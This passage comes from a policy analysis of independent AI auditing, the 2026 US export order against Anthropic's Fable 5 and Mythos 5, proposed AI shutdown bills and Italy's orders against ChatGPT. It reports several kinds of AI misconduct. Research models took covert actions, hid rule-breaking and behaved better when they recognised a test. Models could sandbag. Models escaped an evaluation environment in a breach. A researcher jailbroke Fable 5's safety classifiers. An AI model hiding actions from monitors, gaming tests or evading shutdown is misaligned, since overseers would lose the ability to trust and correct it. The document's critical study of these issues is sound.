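Gujarat was also an easy place to show an improvement, since the regulator, the auditors and the plants all already considered the audits unreliable. An AI evaluator with a public reputation to protect may have much less room to improve. The experiment supports changing how testers are chosen and paid, but it does not show that this would cut misleading AI evaluations by 80%. It also does not show whether the gains would last beyond two years; the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the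 auditors.

The reform was fairly cheap. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, although the figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution causes.

The board approved the changes in 2012 but did not implement them until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. The new scheme includes random assignment, a fixed fee and repeat checks by academic experts. 3ie does not list the accuracy bonus among the changes. The reform took this long even though the regulator had helped to design it and nobody disputed the need for it, so a similar change in AI testing, which developers might well oppose, could take longer.

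### Breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX

Third-party checking also failed in Europe, in the case of breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. Its inspectors announced their visits, and the company hid the evidence before they arrived. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the implants.

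In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the devices themselves, although they had to act on signs of a problem. EU rules for medical devices now require unannounced visits. The scandal shows how little an inspector learns from paperwork and visits that the company can prepare for. The manufacturer deceived its certifier, so the case does not show that the fee bought leniency.

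America's Federal Aviation Administration let some Boeing employees check the company's aircraft on its behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, according to Brundage and colleagues. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared the consequences of raising safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

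Boeing's employees had a formal duty to the regulator but depended on the company for pay and promotion. Anyone who wants to place safety auditors inside AI companies has to decide who will employ them and who can dismiss them.

### Who pays AI testers

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach, and Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by models, are two of the best-known private evaluators. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20, and that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety testing of frontier AI.

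Such groups are generally funded by both donations and payments from developers. METR relies on donations and, as of 2025, did not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepted free use of their models. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a subtler one remains, because an evaluator that publishes a damaging report may lose the access it needs to test the developer's next model.

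Some researchers avoid this problem by relying less on developers. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Researchers who test without a contract have similar freedom, but they usually have only the access the public has.

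Other professions limit how much an auditor can depend on one client, with a common warning level of 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An AI auditor could easily exceed that with a single contract, because there are few frontier developers. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they examine and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

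The same paper lists other ways to pay for audits, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. It calls for progress by the end of 2026 without recommending one option over the others. The shared pool that the Massachusetts amendment would allow is the closest to the arrangement in Gujarat, although AI developers would still choose their evaluators.

### Access, time and the right to publish

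Most outside testers work through the public interface, and Brundage and colleagues describe some practical problems with this. A company may switch to a weaker model when its servers are busy without telling the tester, or update the model during an evaluation. Low limits on the number of questions slow the work. Companies often decline to promise that they won't train on the test questions, which could inflate the next round of results.

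Outside testers have little time. They had a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas certification in aviation takes months. They also have far less computing power than the developer's own safety team. If they find nothing, they may have run out of time.

Control over publication is harder for readers to see. Developers and evaluators usually negotiate confidential contracts, which can specify what the evaluator examines, when it works and what it may publish. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR. METR said the other reports on its website had not needed this approval.

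A developer has a fair claim to remove trade secrets, or instructions that would help an attacker, from an evaluator's report. A right to approve the whole report is much harder to justify, since the developer could use it to soften a conclusion or delay bad news until after a launch. A better contract would let the developer object only to specific confidential details, within a fixed time, and let the evaluator say publicly that something was removed. An outsider can also check the redactions, as METR did when it read the full version of an Anthropic safety document and told the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable.

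Evaluators are beginning to agree on common terms. METR, the research organisation RAND and six other groups founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and it has published a standard called AEF-1. Under this standard, payment must not depend on the results, evaluators must disclose financial ties, and they should choose their own methods. The standard is voluntary, so it helps most if evaluators refuse contracts that do not meet it.

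### When a model recognises the test

Plant managers in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming under both the old and new rules, so they could run the pollution filters that day and switch them off afterwards. AI testers have a similar problem, because a model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario or an implausibly easy chance to cheat.

In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied models that sometimes took covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers varied this awareness and found that models behaved less covertly when they were more aware of being tested. A good result may therefore show only that the model noticed the test. A model that can recognise a test could also hide a dangerous skill by deliberately doing badly.

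Testers can respond by making their scenarios more realistic, studying real use, or examining the model's reasoning and internal activity. Most testers lack the deeper access needed for the last of these. Reading the reasoning will also miss some cases, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on the developer's staff to explain systems and find documents. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about this kind of contact. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

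A week later, OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called the matter a breach of trust but did not describe in detail what the researchers had done.

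The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the firing was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had itself brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak said that "talking to METR" was part of the job. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

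The letter also said that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. It urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow third-party safety monitors inside the company.

The public evidence does not settle which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its investigation and outsiders cannot see what the researchers shared. METR did publish a detailed report on the breach in late August, so the dispute did not keep its findings from the public. A company is entitled to discipline staff who leak secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. But the dismissals may make other employees cautious about talking to evaluators, particularly if they don't know which conversations are safe.

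EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the disagreement as being about how staff may work with outside evaluators. A contract could settle much of this beforehand by listing what the evaluator may see, who may provide it and who decides doubtful cases. California's SB 53 probably would not protect staff who share information with an outside evaluator such as METR, because it covers reports of serious dangers made to the authorities or through internal channels.

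### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to trust the company. The costs in the table are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Work and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months on one system, with some internal information | Obvious dangerous abilities; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that need skilled questioning | $300,000–$600,000 |
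| 2: Moderate | Months; several systems, internal records and staff interviews | Careless practices; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: High | Several years; full access to models and the right to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
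| 4: Very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including inspections of hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor might test a model for three weeks and report finding no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor might repeat the company's tests and confirm that managers followed the release procedure. The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

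The paper requires someone other than the company to pay the auditor only at level 3. This is a practical concession, because few other sources of money exist yet. But the experience in Gujarat is a reason to change this arrangement sooner. Auditors at level 1 largely take the company's statements at face value, so they have the least evidence to help them resist a client who wants a favourable report.

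A high level of assurance also doesn't help if the audit examines the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Even a perfectly independent auditor could not have corrected this, because the law specified what to examine.

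### How far the comparison with pollution holds

The Gujarat reform worked partly because pollution has an agreed measure. The law limited particles to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent technicians sampling the same chimney should get similar numbers. If an auditor's readings were consistently far below the repeat readings, the researchers had good reason to be suspicious.

Dangerous capability has no such measure yet. One tester may get a model to plan a cyberattack while another fails, only because the first is better at prompting it. The worst behaviour testers find is therefore only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Organisations also disagree about what counts as dangerous and often don't say what result would make a model fail.

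This affects some parts of the reform more than others. Neither central payment nor random assignment requires a measure, but random assignment needs enough auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while frontier AI has a handful of evaluators, many with a narrow speciality. A regulator could still choose between two or three qualified groups for each kind of risk.

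Repeat checks could work in a limited form. A second team could run the same test on the same version of a model to see whether the first team had reported its results honestly, but this would not show whether the test was any good. Paying for accuracy is the hardest part to copy because, without a known right answer, it would reward evaluators for agreeing with each other even if they were wrong.

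Auditors can, however, start examining a company's controls without a measure of capability. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors can already compare a company's conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. An auditor sent to OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach could have checked whether the test environment was properly sealed, who received the alerts, and how managers responded to staff concerns.

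NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, part of a US Commerce Department report, similarly accepts that an audit without agreed standards can weigh several factors instead of giving a yes or no. The auditor then has to be especially open about its scope and methods, so readers can judge the conclusion.

But as with the Illinois audit, a company with weak promises can pass easily. Auditors may also just tick boxes, as inspectors of financial audits have often complained. Audits of controls should therefore run alongside attempts to measure what models can do. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) reasonably adds that outside assessment cannot replace a developer's own safety work, since the developer's staff know the systems best.

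The auditors that companies hire under the White House accord could begin with controls of this kind. A government body could then repeat a random fifth of their checks without notice, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

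## The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on voluntary testing, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreigner could use its two newest models without a government licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Most users waited almost three weeks to get access back. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes the order as the first time the US is known to have applied export controls to a particular frontier model.

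### The models and the reported flaw

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that they share one underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against being used for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. The company rates Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

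Fable 5's safeguards rely heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to also block many harmless requests, so that someone who gets past a classifier will usually get only low-risk help. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

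Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower method that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to 9to5Mac, an administration official told Axios that another company's claim to have broken the safeguards had alarmed the government. Axios also reported that officials had earlier tried and failed to stop the release.

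Anthropic later repeated Amazon's requests on other models. Several weaker models identified the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If those results are right, the method gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the government does not appear to have published its own tests.

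### What the order required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect at once. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any country or to transfer it to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the text in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, as Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the security problem and that officials had described the bypass only verbally.

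CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. A US citizen in Ohio could lawfully have kept using Fable 5. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and every answer to a foreigner might have been an unlicensed export. The company decided to disable the models worldwide, but it had little choice because the order allowed no grace period. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

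Access came back in stages.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to a small group of partners |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still off | Back for listed organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn | Controls withdrawn |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Back for approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

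In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). He also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. He noted that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

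By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported. His department kept the right to reconsider, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

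It is unclear which of Anthropic's promises the government demanded and which the company volunteered. The distinction matters because a department could use the threat of export controls to obtain changes that no law lets it order directly. In August, five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration what legal authority it had for such changes and how it recorded them.

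### How export law reaches a chatbot

If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in the next office, US export law treats it as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export". Permanent residents of the United States are normally exempt. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* points out that a global firm might therefore have to grant its lawyers access to an AI tool according to their citizenship instead of their role.

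The Commerce Department usually controls a technology by publishing a rule, but it can also privately notify one company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The department has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. Lutnick's letter used the same method, but it covered every foreigner in the world, whereas the earlier letters named specific buyers.

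Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

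The law firm finds a factual basis for the second ground in public reports of what the models can do, but calls its use for a worldwide restriction unprecedented. It sees two further problems:

- The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A rule from January 2025, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, covered only model weights.
- Users of a chatbot send questions to a company's servers and receive answers, without receiving the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give it power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the power was missing.

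The regulation requires the department to tell the company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk, but not to hand over evidence, hear the company first or set a date for review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Licence applications normally go to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well.

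Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already questioned that process on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the act's interagency and public notice procedure for emerging technologies. They also asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and what would persuade the department to lift the order.

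### The lawsuit and the limits on judges

Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It asked a judge to cancel the order, which it said had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that the department had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the law on economic emergencies. Its complaint called Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three days, "integral to building and operating its platform", as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

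Judges largely cannot review the order under the "arbitrary and capricious" standard that applies to most agency decisions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that provide for public rule-making and judicial review. A company can appeal within the export bureau to the under secretary, Kessler, so an appeal against Lutnick's letter would have gone to Lutnick's subordinate.

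Judges can still hear constitutional claims, including claims that the government took away a right without fair process. They can also hear claims that officials acted entirely outside their powers, but the standard is very high. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a Chinese textile company's place on an export blacklist. The court said a challenger had to show that the department had plainly breached a clear and mandatory limit on its power.

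Legion's best argument was that the department had previously advised that remote use is not an export. Under ordinary review, an agency that departs from its earlier advice without explanation would probably lose. Under the *Changji* standard, Legion would have had to show that the statute clearly forbids treating remote use as an export, and the government could reply that Congress wrote the act broadly because technology changes.

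The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so the judge had no order to cancel. Legion could have argued that the case should continue because the department reserved the right to act again. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on whether the order was legal, so the department can send another letter without an earlier judgment against it.

### Was the order proportionate?

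The four European questions help separate the order's stronger points from its weaker ones, although American courts would not apply them to an export order. The aim was clearly legitimate. Hostile intelligence services would value a model that can break into software, and Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 supports the government's concern.

The order also served that aim to some extent, because nobody abroad could use either model while both were off. That is enough to pass the second question, but the gain may have been small. If Anthropic's tests are right, a Chinese military unit could have got the same demonstration from a Chinese model. Amazon's report concerned Fable 5, and the government has not publicly explained why it also had to cut off the few chosen partners who could use Mythos 5.

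#### Milder measures

The department could have given Anthropic a few days to block the method and suspended Fable 5 only if the company failed. Anthropic had a working repair within 18 days, though no public information shows how much sooner it could have finished. Under a deadline, the flaw would have stayed open until the company repaired it. The extra risk was slight if only Amazon, Anthropic and the government knew the method, but if a foreign service already had it, a suspension would have protected the public better.

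A limit on certain functions would have worked faster in principle. When a classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 already passes it to the less capable Opus 4.8, and Anthropic could have sent far more programming requests the same way. But Amazon's method resembled an ordinary request to repair software, so a filter broad enough to stop it with confidence would also have caught much normal coding. Even so, people who used Fable 5 to write letters or analyse accounts would have kept access to it.

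The government could also have confined the order to the countries named in the regulation on military intelligence, though some foreign agents would have evaded this limit by disguising their location. Exempting trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff would have weakened security much less. Lutnick did this two weeks later with a single letter, and it is hard to see why he could not have done so on the first day.

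Mayer Brown suggests that, in the longer term, the department could instead publish a temporary control based on technical thresholds that apply to every developer. This would take longer than a private letter but would resolve the House members' question about equal treatment.

On the public evidence, the order fails the third question. A function limit and a short deadline would have removed most of the danger, and the government could have granted the exemptions of 26 June at the start. This conclusion would change if the government had evidence that a hostile service was about to use the method.

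#### Costs

The shutdown affected a model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It also cut off partners who were using Mythos 5 to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, so the order may have delayed some of the defensive work that Executive Order 14409 was meant to encourage. Nobody outside government knew how long the order would last or what would end it, and that uncertainty may be worse than the 18-day shutdown for a business deciding whether to rely on American models.

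The five senators argued that such uncertainty would push customers towards Chinese models. They pointed out that the shares of one Chinese developer roughly doubled after the shutdown. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence, but the argument is plausible. A hospital or bank that has lost a supplier overnight has good reason to keep a second one, and many Chinese models have weights that customers can store on their own computers, where no export letter can cut off access.

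### The government's case

The best defence of the order is that officials had to act before they could be sure. A jailbreak can spread online within hours, and fixing the flaw later does not undo an attack that has already succeeded. Anthropic accepts that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak and that someone will probably find a universal one eventually. Officials could reasonably have feared that a narrow jailbreak would soon lead to a broader one.

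They may also have had intelligence they could not disclose. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a complaint from another company, telling the committee, "It wasn't based on a phone call," and that the government had evaluated the risks itself. Publishing the evidence could have revealed what American agencies knew about foreign hackers, or shown others how to copy the bypass.

The government may have tried a milder approach first. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said Anthropic "refused" to fix the flaw before the government imposed the controls, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 Just Got Killed by Export Controls*, an article on the developers' site web-9ja that credits Tom's Hardware. If Sacks is right, the third question becomes much easier for the government to answer. Anthropic's statement does not mention such a request and describes the episode as a misunderstanding.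 Only a dated record of what officials asked for could settle this, and neither side has published one.

Secrecy is a good reason to withhold technical details from the public, but it doesn't explain why the letter gave so few to Anthropic, which already worked with national security agencies on testing. A company needs to know what a flaw is to repair it. A judge could also have examined classified evidence in private if the law had provided for it.

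Later events also weaken the claim of an emergency. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked the one reported method, which suggests that this method was its main concern. Kessler told the committee that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is responsible for assessing models. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI does think that of the old safeguards, the department should explain why it needed a worldwide restriction.

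Critics in Congress objected more to the method than to the aim. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of general rules. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process. Kessler said that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. He also said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in Trump's order. After that warning, a developer may doubt that the government's voluntary tests are really voluntary. OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, without a formal order.

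### The charge of retaliation

Just Security noted that some observers suspected the government had targeted Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The company had refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

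Courts have disagreed about that decision. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government, and found that officials wanted "to make a public example" of it (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate, narrower case. The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a security risk to the Pentagon's systems. It concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused contract terms, not because of its speech (Reason, 2026, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*).

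Neither ruling concerned the export order, which came from another department under another law. In support of the suspicion, officials reportedly wanted to stop the release before anyone had reported a flaw, and they did not restrict other models that, by Anthropic's tests, could do the same things. Against it, the department lifted the controls fairly quickly, and the administration also pressed OpenAI, which had a deal with the Pentagon, to limit GPT-5.6. That was a request, however, rather than an order like the one Anthropic received.

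The charge of favouritism remains unproven. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best". Haphazard policy would explain most of the same facts. Published criteria would have made favouritism easier to detect and protected the department from a false accusation.

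### The Homeland Security shutdown bill

On 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had signed the June letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would create an explicit power to shut down a model (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to keep the technical means to suspend individual accounts, cut off all users or shut the model down.

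The secretary of homeland security could issue an order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

- The model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of damage.
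- It hid an ability, intention or action from the systems that monitor it or shut it down.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then check that it had. If the company disobeyed, it could have to pay up to $20 million a day.

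A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The secretary would have to send Congress a report that names the company, explains the decision and lists the actions ordered. The bill sets no deadline for this report and does not require the secretary to publish it.

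#### Would it have handled the June case better?

The bill would probably not have allowed the June order. Nobody had reported any harm from Fable 5, and tricking a model into helping is misuse, which is different from the model pursuing its own goal. The government could argue that a model that gives forbidden help in a high-stakes setting is acting against its developer's instructions, but Amazon's researchers appear to have found the flaw through the kind of structured testing that the bill excludes. The same exclusion might also cover the Hugging Face breach, which began during an OpenAI evaluation, although OpenAI's models had left the controlled environment by the time they attacked.

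More importantly, the bill leaves the Commerce Department's export powers untouched. Lutnick could have sent the same letter with the bill in force.

Its procedure is still an improvement in some respects, since it requires the order to be proportionate and lets the company go to court. But the department does not have to let the company repair a fault first, and an order has no expiry date. The FRONTIER Act, another bill from July, addresses both points. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes emergency orders that the commerce secretary could issue against an "imminent catastrophic risk".

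| | June order | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | An incident that has already occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Chance to repair first | Not required | Not required | Required, unless the danger is too urgent |
| Time limit | None | None | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days, renewable, for a final one |
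| Review | Appeal within the department; very limited court review | Reconsideration, then the appeals court | Fast hearing at which the government must justify the order, then the courts |
| Report to Congress | Not required for each letter | Required for each order | A copy of each order, and a report twice a year |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have had to tell Anthropic the basis for the order and what would end it. The bill counts help with a cyber weapon as a catastrophic risk only if the help is not otherwise publicly available. The outcome of a hearing would therefore have depended on whether other models could do what Fable 5 did, and the department would have had to respond to Anthropic's tests with tests of its own.

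The bill has gaps too. A provisional order could last more than twice as long as the June shutdown. The bill would provide the only federal process for restricting a frontier model over an imminent catastrophe, but a commerce secretary could try to avoid that process by citing foreign military intelligence again. Applying the same safeguards to any federal order against a model, whatever its stated ground, would prevent this. Congress has until its session ends on 3 January 2027 to pass either bill. After that, sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

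## Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

In March 2023, three years before the US government restricted Fable 5, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, used ordinary privacy law to stop ChatGPT nationwide. The service returned within a month. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in 2026 because Ireland's regulator should have taken over the case. In 2025, the Garante used the same legal power to issue an order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. DeepSeek denied that European law applied to it. The order appears to still be in force.

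### The order of March 2023

On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT suffered a data breach involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, as AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the Garante read about the breach in the press and opened an investigation on its own initiative. On 30 March its president, Pasquale Stanzione, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

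The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list four grounds:

- OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting and using their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
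- OpenAI's terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over, but nothing checked users' ages, so younger children could get unsuitable answers.

The breach helped to prompt the order but is not one of these grounds.

The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to respond. OpenAI cut off access from Italy on the evening of 31 March and began refunding subscribers, according to VareseNews' *ChatGPT e privacy* (2023). In *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale* (2023), the jurist Vitalba Azzollini defended the Garante by pointing out that it had limited data processing and had not blocked the service. The distinction is legally correct but makes little practical difference, because a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type.

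### How the service came back

OpenAI emailed the Garante on 3 April to offer a meeting, and its executives spoke to the board by video two days later. On 11 April the board set nine conditions, which appear in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had until 30 April to meet the first seven:

1. Publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT.
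2. Let people in Italy object to the use of data that OpenAI had obtained about them from others.
3. Let them correct false information about themselves or, if that was technically impossible, have it erased.
4. Show users the privacy notice before they registered or returned.
5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead.
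6. If it chose legitimate interest, let users object to training on their conversations.
7. Ask users in Italy their age and turn away those who said they were too young.

OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for stronger age checks by 31 May.

The Garante promised to suspend its order once OpenAI met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI made its privacy policy more visible and gave people across the EU a new form to opt out of having their data used in training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. The order therefore brought some benefit to people in countries that had taken no such action.

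The campaign and the age-check plan were due after the service had returned, when the Garante had less leverage. The Garante later found that OpenAI had not carried out the campaign as ordered, a finding OpenAI disputed.

### The fine and the Rome judgment

The Garante brought formal charges in January 2024, adopted its decision on 2 November and announced it on 20 December. Besides the missing campaign, it found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach to it, had not identified a legal basis before it began training, had not informed people properly and had no system for checking users' ages. It imposed the €15 million fine and ordered a new six-month media campaign.

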